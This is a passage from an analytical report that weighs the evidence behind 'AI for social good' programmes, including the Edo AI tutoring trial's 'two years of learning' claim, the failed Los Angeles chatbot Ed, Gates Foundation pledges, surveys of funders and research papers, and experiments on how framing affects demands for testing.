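De Simone and colleagues checked this with Lee bounds, a method that removes pupils from the group with better test attendance until both groups have the same share of pupils with scores. It removes the highest scorers first and then, in a separate calculation, the lowest. They report that the effect stayed positive and significant in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the published numbers. Equalising the shares would require removing about 22 per cent of the tutored pupils who took the test. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 22 per cent lowers the average by about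 0.38 standard deviations, which is more than the whole effect. The researchers may have used a narrower sample, or other information about the pupils that narrows the range of estimates. A second check, which gave more weight to pupils who resembled the missing ones, left the results largely unchanged.

The result also depends heavily on one school. Without Idia College, which had a third of the pupils, the effect on the final test falls from 0.31 to 0.16. The paper attributes this to the smaller sample. A smaller sample would make the estimate less certain but would not by itself halve it.

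The trial may also have understated the benefit, because some teachers let comparison pupils into the sessions and pupils from both groups mixed during the school day. The trial is good evidence that a supervised programme of this kind can help pupils with their English, but weak evidence about how much.

### How six weeks became two years

World Bank staff announced the result before the paper came out, in a blog post titled *From chalkboards to chatbots*, calling it "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks". The paper, published in May 2025, gave a range of 1.5 to 2 years of "business-as-usual" schooling. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that pupils could make "years' worth of academic progress in just weeks". The Decoder, a technology publication, ran the headline *AI tutoring helps Nigerian students gain two years of learning*, which left out the lower figure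 and the word "equivalent". Bank staff also opened another post, *People-centered AI in education*, with the claim.

The upper figure is for the whole test, including the questions about AI and digital skills. English, which the programme was meant to teach, gives the lower one. Both come from a method that Evans and Yuan, in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, proposed because policymakers struggle to interpret standard deviations:

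equivalent years = effect of the programme ÷ what pupils normally gain in a year

An effect of 0.24 standard deviations equals 1.5 years only if pupils normally gain about 0.16 standard deviations a year. That annual gain is very small, which is why the result in years is so large. *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics* (Baird and Pane, 2019) gives an example in which an effect of 0.13 equals 0.22 years, which implies a normal annual gain of about 0.59. The table converts the results from Edo and Brazil at both rates.

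| Normal gain in a year | English in Edo (0.24) | Letrus (0.095) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16, implied by the Edo paper | 1.5 years | 0.6 years |
| 0.59, implied by Baird and Pane's example | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |

Neither rate is right for every pupil, because learning slows with age and differs between countries and tests. The same improvement in English can equal five or eighteen months of schooling, depending on the comparison. NWEA's *Learning during COVID-19* makes the same point about pupils in the pandemic, and RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) says the measure has "major flaws", even though readers like it.

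The paper's own forecast shows that converting test gains into years of schooling can give implausible results. De Simone and colleagues found that pupils who attended more days gained more, and they extended this trend to a full school year. At the attendance seen in the trial, they predict a gain of 1.55 standard deviations, which at their conversion rate is about ten years of schooling in one year. A 15-year-old does not have ten years of English left to learn at school, so either the gains level off at some point or the conversion stops making sense, and probably both are true.

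"Two years of learning" also suggests that pupils had covered two years of lessons and would keep what they had learned. They took the test as the programme ended, and nobody yet knows how much they remembered afterwards. The paper's estimate that each dollar spent returns between $161 and $260 in higher wages assumes the benefit lasts through a 40-year working life. It also relies on Kenyan data for the link between skills and wages, because there were none for Nigeria.

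The conversion matters for the hypothesis about equity appeals because it divides a gain by what pupils normally learn, so the same gain looks larger where schools are worse. A programme that raised English scores by the same amount in a rich country would have a smaller headline figure. Someone who reads only the headline cannot tell how much of the figure reflects the programme's effect and how much reflects the pupils' need. The researchers did not invent the measure to make gains in worse schools look larger, and they also published the effects in standard deviations.

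The bank's staff also appeal openly to need in their recommendations. They write that bringing such a programme to places without computers, electricity or internet would take serious investment, but that "the learning crisis is too deep" for traditional approaches to work fast enough. In the same post they ask for more testing, including whether the effects last and whether the method works in ordinary lessons. They use need to argue for spending on expansion, but not to excuse a lack of evidence.

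### Ed, the Los Angeles chatbot

In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the United States, introduced a chatbot called Ed. Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent, presented it as a personal assistant for pupils. It was supposed to use their grades, test results and attendance to suggest lessons and sources of help, and to keep parents informed in their own languages. The district started with about 100 schools that it considered most in need of improvement, so many of the pupils who were furthest behind tried it first.

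AllHere, a start-up that had previously worked on messages to families about absences, developed Ed for Los Angeles. The district agreed to pay the company up to $6 million over five years and had paid about half of that when the project failed. Because Ed was made for Los Angeles, no study from another school system could have shown whether it worked. The district could have used the staged launch to find out, by choosing at random which of its struggling schools went first.

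By mid-June, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, and its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, was no longer chief executive. The district switched off the chatbot, and the company later filed for bankruptcy. A former AllHere engineer told The 74, an American education news site, that Ed had handled pupils' data in ways that broke the district's privacy rules.

In November 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They alleged that she had obtained almost $10 million from investors by deceiving them, for example by claiming revenue of about $3.7 million for 2020 when AllHere had earned about $11,000.

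The charges concern what investors heard about the company's finances, so they don't show whether Ed could have helped pupils. Testing the chatbot would not have exposed false accounts, so a school district that depends on a small supplier needs both to test the product and to have an auditor check the supplier's accounts.

The district's carelessness may have come from general enthusiasm for AI rather than from the promise to help struggling pupils. If the prosecutors are right, investors also failed to notice that the company had almost no revenue, even though they had their own money at stake and no charitable reason to go easy on it.

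### The Gates Foundation's $400 million

On 14 September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged about $400 million for AI in schools. Wayan Vota, who hosted the 2009 online debate about laptops in education, compared the pledge with Espírito Santo's purchase in *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (2026): "Brazil had the order right. Gates has it backwards." He argues that the foundation committed the money before anyone had a result comparable to the Letrus trial for the tools it cites as proof. He also objects to a prediction in its annual Goalkeepers report that the most promising AI tools will be in broad use within three years. He says that in two decades of writing about technology in schools, he has seen people skip the stage between pilot and expansion but has never seen them shorten it.

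Vota is also more critical of his favourite example than many promoters are. He had praised Letrus twice based on J-PAL's summaries, then read the working paper and told his readers that the study's sample lacked rural schools and had better internet connections.

The foundation has described its approach to evidence, though not in connection with this pledge. Two of its staff, including its lead on AI in education, wrote the World Bank's *The future is Africa* with colleagues from the bank and from Fab AI, which works on AI for schools. The paper appeals directly to equity, calling for "the world's best technologies to help those learning the least". It also calls for quality checks from the first concept to large-scale use, pilots in real schools and evidence on learning. Fab AI is developing benchmarks that test what AI tools produce, and is running studies of whether the tools work, with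 support from the foundation and the British government.

This plan is reasonable and covers more than accuracy, but the post does not say what result a product must achieve before a funder pays to expand it. The authors concede that few products report any evidence yet, although schools in poorer countries already use hundreds of them.

Whether Vota's charge is fair depends on what the pledged $400 million pays for. Some of it could go to the trials he wants. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told GeekWire that its education work was "still on a relatively small scale", which could mean most decisions about expansion are still to come. Not every new tool needs a trial like Brazil's at the start, but a tool does need one before it reaches millions of pupils.

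Cost is a poor reason to skip testing. The Edo programme cost about $48 per pupil, or roughly $32,000 for all 657 pupils. One per cent of the pledge would pay for more than 120 programmes of that size, although tests and researchers would cost extra.

*The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools* (Lake, 2026) reports a different worry among teachers, that the technology could "end up widening" the divide it is meant to close. The Edo trial gives them some support. Pupils at every level gained, but those with better earlier marks and those from better-off homes gained more. For many of the poorest pupils, the sessions were among their first experiences with a computer. The World Bank's announcement said that the programme had benefited everyone, "not just the highest achievers", but did not mention that the highest achievers had benefited most. A programme can help poor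 pupils and still leave them further behind, so average results alone cannot show whether it has narrowed the divide as promised.

Better-off school systems are not especially cautious about AI either. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Schools Spend Billions on AI* that American districts are spending billions of dollars on AI, and that some of their officials feel overwhelmed by the number of products on offer. If schools in rich countries also buy first and look for evidence later, any haste by the foundation may be due more to habits common in education than to sympathy for the poor.

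## What funding calls, research papers and summits ask for

Decisions made before a programme exists often determine whether anyone tests it. A funder that wants to know whether a tool improved people's lives has to say so when it invites proposals and allow time and money for a study. Two recent surveys cover what funders and researchers have written about AI for social good.

### The terms of the grant

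*Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) analysed 35 documents from 23 funders, dating from 2017 to 2025 and covering about $410 million. Nineteen were calls for proposals and 16 were grant announcements. To find them, the researchers searched Google as an applicant might, using combinations of words such as "social good", "AI" and "grant", then followed links from the 296 pages that came up. They kept only documents that funders had published themselves, and left out prizes and schemes that offered training or computing power but no money.

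One researcher coded every document, a colleague checked each one, and the team grouped the codes into themes. They placed the themes on a spectrum, from funders starting with what the technology can do to funders giving equal weight to understanding the problem and the people who have it.

| | Common approach | Less common approach |
|---|---|---|
| Community involvement | Consult local people, often only when putting the tool to use | Let them help choose the problem and define success (Science Foundation Ireland) |
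| Evaluation | Judge technical performance and potential to grow, or ask for publications | Judge benefits to the local community as well (Lacuna Fund) |
| After the grant | No further money once the tool is in use | Plan for local people to maintain and use the results (Lacuna Fund) |

Google's AI Impact Challenge took the common approach to evaluation. Google scored applications on impact, use of AI, feasibility and scalability. To score well on impact, applicants needed a clear plan to deploy their model, and Google suggested measuring speed, accuracy, cost or scale. A tool could do well on all of these measures without improving anyone's health or income. Microsoft wrote that its AI for Earth grants would "demonstrate how AI can deliver results more rapidly, accurately, and efficiently", which assumes the benefit before anyone has checked for it.

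The length of the grants is a further obstacle. They ran from three months to five years, with a median of a year and a half. In Peru, researchers tested pupils about 15 months after the laptops arrived. A team with a grant of median length that waited as long would have three months left to build its tool, find schools and analyse the results. The Canadian and Swedish aid agencies behind one climate programme told applicants to find their own money to keep their innovation going. Funding can therefore run out around the time researchers could start to measure outcomes.

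Some funders combined an appeal to equity with urgency. The same two agencies wanted to ensure that "developing countries are not left behind in the AI revolution", and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation wrote that helping non-profits use AI had "never been more urgent". Lin and colleagues point out that this assumes the benefits of AI will transfer directly to new places.

The study is weaker evidence of lower standards than it may seem. It uses "many" and "a few" without counting how many documents took each approach. The researchers read only English texts and describe their sample as neither exhaustive nor representative. They also did not compare these grants with grants that have no social purpose, whose funders may ask for just as little. A small early grant should not require proof of better health or learning, for the reasons Abrol and colleagues gave in setting out the four levels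 of evaluation.

Community involvement also differs from outcome evidence, although both count towards a "balanced" approach in the study. Wellcome, a British health foundation, went further on involvement than most. After its first prize for mental health data attracted few applicants from South Africa, it designed the next one with the African Population and Health Research Center. Applicants had to include people who had experienced mental illness, and community engagement made up 10 per cent of the score. This should produce better questions and fewer mistakes, but a team can consult people at every stage without finding out whether its work helped them.

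### Papers that describe no test and name no place

Most papers in the newer field of AI agents for social good do not report trying the systems in practice. These agents plan, coordinate, monitor or carry out tasks with some independence. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on agents for purposes such as disaster relief, health and public administration. Only 28 of them (25 per cent) described any real-world use or small-scale test. The others presented an idea or ran a simulation. The share reporting use or testing was about the same for older and newer kinds of agent.

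Even the 25 per cent figure overstates the outcome evidence, because a trial with a few recruited participants was enough to count.

The researchers also recorded whether each paper named a place where the system would work, and 82 papers (73 per cent) did not. They sorted the papers by the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of 17 aims for 2030. Between 37 and 40 per cent of papers on health or the environment named a place, but only 13 per cent of those on institutions and social policy did. That last figure fell to zero when the researchers excluded vague answers such as "global".

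Location matters most when it comes to institutions. According to the Indian government's figures, Aadhaar checks failed about eight times as often in Jharkhand as in Gujarat. Designers cannot plan for a difference like that unless they have a particular state in mind.

The survey's main limitation is that two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so they may have missed pilots described only in the full text. If a quarter of the 84 papers with no apparent test did include such a pilot, the true share with a test would be 44 per cent. Nemkova and colleagues accept this limitation and say they measured how researchers present their work in public.

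One team member also coded 50 papers by hand and agreed with each model on the extent of real-world use in 70 per cent of cases, although the 50 deliberately included papers on which the models had disagreed. The figure for missing places is more reliable, because the team checked that label by hand for all 112 papers. The grouping by goal was more arbitrary, because the team put a paper with several goals under the lowest-numbered one. A paper on both health (goal 3) and justice (goal 16), for example, counted as health. The pattern held in seven of the eight alternative analyses.

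The survey shows that a good cause does not ensure testing. To show that it discourages testing, researchers would have to compare these papers with papers on agents for banks or warehouses, since many of those agents may also never be tested outside the laboratory.

### Urgency, risk and proof in the Goalkeepers report

Few funders have as much influence over these choices as the Gates Foundation, which co-founded Horizon1000. In September 2026, alongside its annual Goalkeepers report, the foundation pledged $1 billion over two years, including about $400 million for AI in schools. According to *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026), about $400 million more is for health, and roughly $100 million each is for farming and for data in neglected languages.

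The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) combines an appeal to equity with urgency in its subtitle, "AI, equity, and the Choice We Can't Delay". It warns that AI, left to the market, "will be designed by and for the richest people in the world". The foundation's summary, *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026), adds that decisions made in the next 12 to 18 months could determine whether the benefits reach people everywhere. The reason it gives is that AI is developing quickly, which is true but does not explain why the opportunity should close by early 2028.

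Even if the deadline is right, it leaves time for testing. The trial of AI Consult went from announcement to finished manuscript in nine months. A trial that began when the foundation made its pledge could report to funders within the 12 months. The deadline is therefore a reason to start trials at once rather than skip them.

Bill Gates discusses risk briefly in his introduction, calling the dangers to jobs, security and institutions "real" and referring readers to a separate essay because he wants to concentrate on AI's potential to widen access. In that essay, which he had published in August, he wrote more bluntly that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer" or the "worst source of injustice", and he acknowledged a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry. Pollard lists fraud, disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among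 the dangers Gates named. These are serious, but they are mostly harms that people could do with AI. A funder of well-meant tools also faces the more ordinary risk that a tool gives bad advice or makes no difference.

Gates describes meeting Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Rwanda who has to judge whether a child's fever is dangerous without tests or a doctor at hand. He writes, with some caution, that AI could transform such decisions "if developed and used well". Ngendahayo's story is good evidence that health workers need help, but it is no evidence that AI provides it. The foundation is more confident in its summary, stating that AI could speed up progress "and in some places it already has".

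The summary says that for AI to benefit everyone, it must work in every language, it must draw on local data and suit local conditions, and countries must have the expertise and access to shape it themselves. These conditions are sensible, since a chatbot that cannot understand its users is not worth a trial, but they do not include testing. AI Consult came close to meeting all three, because a Nairobi clinic network built it around Kenyan guidelines for its own staff, and the trial still found no significant benefit for patients. One of the health tools in the new pledge would do a similar job, checking clinicians' reports for symptoms they had overlooked.

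The foundation has also published principles for its use of AI. The first set, from 2023, included regular privacy and security assessments, Devex reported that year. The foundation's *Harnessing AI to improve the lives and well-being of vulnerable communities* says an outside committee now advises on ethics, safety and programme design. Grand Challenges' *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use* required applicants for one round of grants to explain how they would limit harm from language models. These checks cover safety and conduct, so an ineffective tool could pass them all.

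Mark Suzman, the chief executive, came somewhat closer to addressing outcomes in *Principles guiding our work with AI* (October 2026), where he wrote that progress requires listening to communities and investing in data on "who is being reached and who is still being left behind". Such data would identify exclusion errors but would not measure whether the people reached were better off. Suzman also told Bishop that AI's efficiencies could not make up for the billions that governments had cut from global health.

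### The keynote at AI for Good

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, organises the annual AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, where funders, companies and governments meet. In July 2025 it invited Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, to give a keynote. She called it "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the belief that technology can fix political and social problems.

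By her account in *AI for Good [Appearance?]* (2025), she had submitted her abstract more than a month before the talk and her slides a week before. Two hours before the talk, organisers told her it needed substantial changes and that she could either turn it into an informal conversation without slides or remove material. She removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she also cut a slide accusing Meta of obtaining data illegally.

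The last disagreement was over a slide headed "No AI for War Crimes", which showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. Birhane refused to drop it. The organisers told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later, and she gave the talk with the slide in it.

In a short public reply, the ITU told Coda Story that every speaker was free to give "personal viewpoints" on what technology does in society. It did not deny having demanded cuts. Birhane said that nobody from the ITU or the summit contacted her afterwards. The details of the negotiation come from Birhane, and reports at the time, such as Jefford (2025) in *Daily Brief*, presented them as her accusation, though the ITU has had the chance to contradict her.

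The dispute has less to do with evidence of benefit than one might expect, given how often it is cited against the whole idea of AI for good. The organisers objected to Birhane's statements about a war and about named companies. Her slides, published as *AI for Social Good* (2025), include several headed "AI technologies often fail to live up to their claims", and she ends by arguing that impact should mean outcomes for society, not engineering outputs or the number of people at a summit. She does not report any objection to those slides. The organisers seem to have been protecting their relations with governments and companies, as an ordinary trade fair might also do.

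By her count, 37 of the 82 main-stage speakers came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society groups. That is more than four people with an interest in selling AI for each person from the two groups most likely to ask for proof.

### Evaluation at the 2026 summit

A year later, the ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) still led with attendance, reporting more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries at the summit and a related forum. A new AI for Good Global Commission met for the first time and called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and "real-world AI solutions", according to IISD, a think tank. In the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), published by ECNL, civil society groups welcomed the commission but asked for a meaningful part in it.

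Evaluation did come up more. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) reports that government officials and heads of state complained of having no dependable way to judge AI systems. Officials wanted to know what criteria to use when buying one. A UN scientific panel on AI had similarly found, in its preliminary report, that methods for assessing risks were limited and almost no studies followed systems over time. IDinsight has an interest here because it carries out evaluations, co-hosted the meeting it describes and develops its guidance with support from the Gates Foundation. Still, it is a better sign when officials ask how to test products, not only how to get them.

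It advised evaluating the particular service and the people it serves, instead of "AI" in general. It also warned that an outside evaluator who only repeats a vendor's figures is worse than none, because officials will trust the result. Less convincingly, IDinsight suggests that ministries track measures they can collect now, such as consultation times or how often staff override the system, rather than wait years for an impact study, by which time the technology will have changed. But in the English lung cancer trial, faster reports did not lead to faster diagnoses. Ministries need quick measures to catch faults, but someone has to check at least once that when these measures improve, health or learning improves too.

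### Does the label protect weak evidence?

Birhane told Goudarzi that companies use AI for social good "as a shield", pointing to good works while they supply technology for war. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, ahead of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, she said the label lets companies tell critics "you can't criticize us". Meanwhile, she said, governments adopt AI based on "potentials and promises". She wants governments to demand sound evidence of benefit as well as records of harm, and would abandon the term "AI for social good".

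An earlier version of this criticism concerned the Gates Foundation, which in 2023 invited proposals for $100,000 grants to use language models in poorer countries. Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure (2023) warned in *The Gates Foundation's new AI initiative* that the "unfettered imposition" of such tools on fragile health systems risked doing far more harm than good. The Center for Genetics and Society republished the passage. The foundation's budget was $3 million, enough for about 30 projects. Small experiments are a reasonable response to uncertainty, so the objection carries more weight against a pledge of $1 billion.

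The critics are right that the evidence is thin. J-PAL, which is much friendlier to AI, agrees that completed studies are "still scarce". It is harder to show that the "AI for social good" label is responsible, because trials of patient outcomes are also rare for AI medical devices on the American market, most of which are sold as ordinary commercial products. Birhane suggests a better comparison when she says that many small community projects do excellent work without using the label. Her claim would be stronger if labelled projects had weaker evidence than unlabelled ones of similar size and purpose.

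She also said that these summits had seen "very little discussion" of whether the evidence was sound. At the Indian summit, the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome announced Evidence for AI in Health, a $60 million programme to produce sound evidence, which they describe in *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). Its first round is for tools that are past the early stages of development and help front-line staff in Africa and Asia with tasks such as diagnosis and referral. The studies will include randomised trials, research on costs and surveys of whether staff and patients trust the tools. J-PAL and the African Population and Health Research Center will help to run the programme, and the results will be free to read.

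The funders justified it by noting that only four of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries. This could mean that tools for poor patients are held to a lower standard, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that most developers and research budgets are in rich countries. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many tools were in use in each group of countries.

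In the same announcement, Trevor Mundel, the Gates Foundation's president of global health, still expressed the old confidence, saying that AI was already having a positive impact, "reducing inequities". The three funders' evaluation programme is also small beside the funding for deployment. The foundation's own pledge for AI in health is almost seven times as large, although some of that pledge may also pay for trials. The announcement does not commit the funders to stop paying for a tool that fails its evaluation.

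J-PAL's playbook, published the same month, gives governments more specific advice. It recommends comparing AI with non-AI alternatives, which the tutoring trial in Edo State did not do, and learning from earlier technologies that disappointed, including classroom laptops and improved cookstoves. J-PAL specialises in trials and would benefit from greater demand for them, but that does not make its advice wrong.

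Other people with a strong record on evidence want to go faster. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity known for expanding cheap health programmes that trials had already supported, and left to lead an AI Access Initiative. *Why AI for good still isn't scaling* (Cheney, 2025) reports that Bahl blames small, disconnected pilots for creating "digital graveyards". Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which funding stops after deployment. Bahl wants to replace grants of $250,000 with grants of $25 million, approve them more quickly and start "learning by doing".

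Grants of that size would make proper testing affordable. Five per cent of $25 million is $1.25 million, while five per cent of $250,000 is $12,500, which would hardly pay for a survey. But mistakes also cost more when grants are larger, and learning by doing works only if someone records what happens to people who go without the tool.

Bahl acknowledges that the initiative will not necessarily start with "the poorest of the poor", because it is looking for places where success is easier. That is defensible as a way to learn, but it fits poorly with an appeal to the 3.5 billion people living in poverty. She and her colleagues used evidence as one criterion in narrowing the possible uses of AI to three. They chose software to help clinicians with diagnosis as one of the three, six months before the disappointing results from Nairobi appeared.

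## Experiments on whether a good cause changes what people demand

Comparing grants, summits and welfare schemes cannot isolate the effect of an appeal to helping the poor. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to read about the same AI system with or without a stated benefit to disadvantaged people, then asking how much testing or oversight the system needs. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest studies test other ways of describing AI's benefits, or test the effect of good causes in settings unrelated to AI.

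### Stories about AI's benefits

The closest matching experiment concerns the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut buildings' energy use and carbon emissions. Others read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries, and a control group read neither. The table gives the change in each group's average answer, compared with the control group, on scales from −100 to 100.

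| Outcome | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |

The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that positive messages lowered support for regulation. The fall of 4.2 points was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even on a one-sided test, the more lenient kind (p = 0.069). A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. Support for regulation was also high in the control group, at 42, so most of it would have remained even after the largest fall in that range.

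The positive text had a much clearer effect on how much people wanted the technology. This may be partly because the text described energy savings in buildings, the purpose of the subsidies, while the regulation would apply to AI companies in general. An equity appeal also differs from an environmental one because its readers are judging a tool that other people will have to live with.

Another American experiment, run in May 2024, had a similar result. In it, 829 people read a mock news article about how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and schools, 877 read one about AI's risks in the same areas, and 1,330 read neither. The article on benefits made people more supportive of developing AI, but it did not reduce their support for federal regulation. It also had no significant effect on whether they agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise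 before releasing more AI applications. The article on risks raised agreement with that statement by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale. Of all the questions in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring how much evidence people require before AI is released.

Short slogans may have even less effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a one-sentence message that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", which resembles the language of AI for social good. Of the people who read it, 59 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who read no such message.

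People seem to judge whether AI should be used separately from how it should be controlled. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults. Those who expected more benefit from AI were much more likely to support its use, but expected benefit was far less related to whether they wanted AI managed or regulated. These are correlations, and people who already like AI may see more benefits in it.

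The same survey gives some reason to think that people would be receptive to an equity appeal. Respondents who wanted more equality between social groups tended to be more supportive of AI, although such people are often more sceptical of other technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that these people may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies, but the survey did not show respondents a message making that claim.

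These studies measured general opinions about AI, and people with strict general opinions can still be lenient towards a particular programme they like. The results therefore don't rule out that a good cause lowers the standard of evidence people require. For example, someone who would otherwise reject a tool that had passed only an accuracy test might approve it after hearing about its benefits. That person would be accepting weaker evidence, even if they still told a pollster that the government should regulate AI.

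### Messages about harm to the poor

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a larger set of tests, with 7,867 American adults in three rounds between July 2022 and March 2023. The institute is a non-profit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems. The messages it tested often described poor people and ethnic minorities as victims of biased AI, but none presented an AI programme as a way of helping them.

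The messages changed people's understanding modestly. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5 per cent higher among people who read that AI echoes the interests of people in power than in a control group that read nothing. For a version that mentioned bias but not power, the increase was 1.75 per cent.

In the first round, the institute also asked whether companies should have to pass an independent assessment of their AI's effects on vulnerable people, and whether existing companies should halt their use of AI until they had passed. But it published only the messages' effects on understanding, so the results do not show whether any message changed the demand for checks.

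In the brief for campaigners, FrameWorks Institute says that people generally see technology's purpose as good, which makes it harder for them to think critically about its effects. It says they tend to blame harm on individual wrongdoers instead of the technology or the companies that made it. If this is right, an AI programme may get the benefit of the doubt before anyone mentions the poor. That would support one of the rival explanations, general enthusiasm for technology. The surveys are also old for this subject, since the first round came before ChatGPT's release.

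Concern for disadvantaged groups can also make people stricter than the evidence warrants. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) showed business decision-makers arguments that algorithms can never escape bias. The managers became more likely to abandon AI and have people review cases by hand, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. A health ministry with no staff to review cases by hand might decide differently.

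### Guessing what poor people would accept

People who approve a programme for the poor are rarely poor themselves, so they must guess what its users would tolerate. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, tested how accurate such guesses are, using decisions about welfare benefits in the United States and Britain.

Participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that decided benefits claims faster but wrongly rejected more people. In the American study, the public servant took eight weeks. The AI saved between one and six weeks but made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful rejections. Participants scored each combination from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while others answered as they thought the other group would, so people who were not claiming benefits at the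 time tried to think like claimants.

| | United States (987 people) | Britain (1,462 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful rejections people would accept to save a week | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much less willing claimants were to accept the AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |

The British non-claimants overestimated even though they could earn a small bonus for each accurate guess. Knowing someone on benefits did not clearly make their guesses more accurate. British claimants guessed non-claimants' answers about right. The gaps are small on a 100-point scale, but their direction is the same in both countries, and Dong and colleagues predicted the British result in advance.

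The study does not test an equity appeal, but it suggests how one could lower standards without anyone being careless or dishonest. An official who wants to help people quickly may sincerely believe that those people would accept more mistakes than they actually would. The result applies best to systems like Jordan's, where an algorithm decides who gets a benefit, and less well to Togo in 2020, where many people had no slower but more accurate service to fall back on.

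Some British participants learned that claimants could ask for a review if they felt their rejection was unfair. This made no significant difference to how many errors participants would accept in return for speed, which is relevant to programmes that promise to correct their mistakes later.

### Does kindness make a product seem better?

A good cause might also make people think that a product works better. In *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2015), the marketing researchers Alexander Chernev and Sean Blair found that people rated a company's products more highly when the company gave to charity. This happened even when the charity had nothing to do with the product and people could try the product themselves, for example by tasting a wine. The effect weakened when people thought the company was acting out of self-interest.

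If this "benevolent halo" extends to AI, people will expect a tool to work better because of who offers it, and will see less need to test it. They should then demand less testing from a charity than from a technology company making the same promise. Horizon1000 is backed by both a charity and a technology company.

The comparison has limits. Chernev and Blair studied shoppers, who had little to lose from a wrong guess, while a ministry buying software for clinics has advisers and more reason to check. The companies in their studies also did good separately from the product. An AI tutor for poor children is itself the good deed, which could make the halo stronger. It could also make people ask whether the tutor works, because the children benefit only if it does.

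### Do donors reward proof?

Charities have a stronger reason to test their programmes if evidence that they work brings in more money. Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested whether it does in *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2017), using fundraising letters mailed by Freedom from Hunger, an American charity. All the letters told the story of a person the charity had helped, and some also described scientific research on the programme's impact. On average, adding the research changed neither how many people gave nor how much.

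That average combines opposite reactions among recent donors. Those who had made large gifts became more likely to give when they read about the research, while those who had made small gifts gave less. Karlan and Wood suggest that large donors care more about what their money achieves, and that small donors may give for the good feeling it brings, which reading about evidence can spoil.

This suggests that a charity that runs an AI programme and relies on small gifts gains little in donations from paying for a trial. Foundations and aid agencies probably behave more like the large donors, since they employ people to judge results. But the letters contained only good news, so they do not show how donors would react to learning that a programme had never been tested or that a trial had found no benefit.

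### Objections to the test itself

People may accept an untested programme and still object to testing it. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Michelle Meyer, Patrick Heck and colleagues, 2019) covers 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Some participants rated how appropriate it was to give everyone policy A, others rated giving everyone policy B, and others rated a randomised test of A against B. Participants often rated the test as less appropriate than either policy. The examples ranged from health care to reducing poverty, and people who worked in the relevant field objected as much as other people did.

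This could explain some weak testing even if appeals to equity played no part in it. For instance, Negroponte's refusal to run trials of his laptops may have offended fewer people than the trials would have.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied in *The Minimum Mean Paradox* (2019) that the averages can mislead. A person who dislikes policy B will also dislike a test that gives B to half the participants. If different people dislike different policies, the test can get the lowest average even though nobody objects to testing as such. In this invented example, three people rate each option from 1 to 5:

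| | A for everyone | B for everyone | Test of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second person | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Third person | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Each person rates the test the same as the policy they like least, so people appear to dislike testing only when the ratings are averaged.

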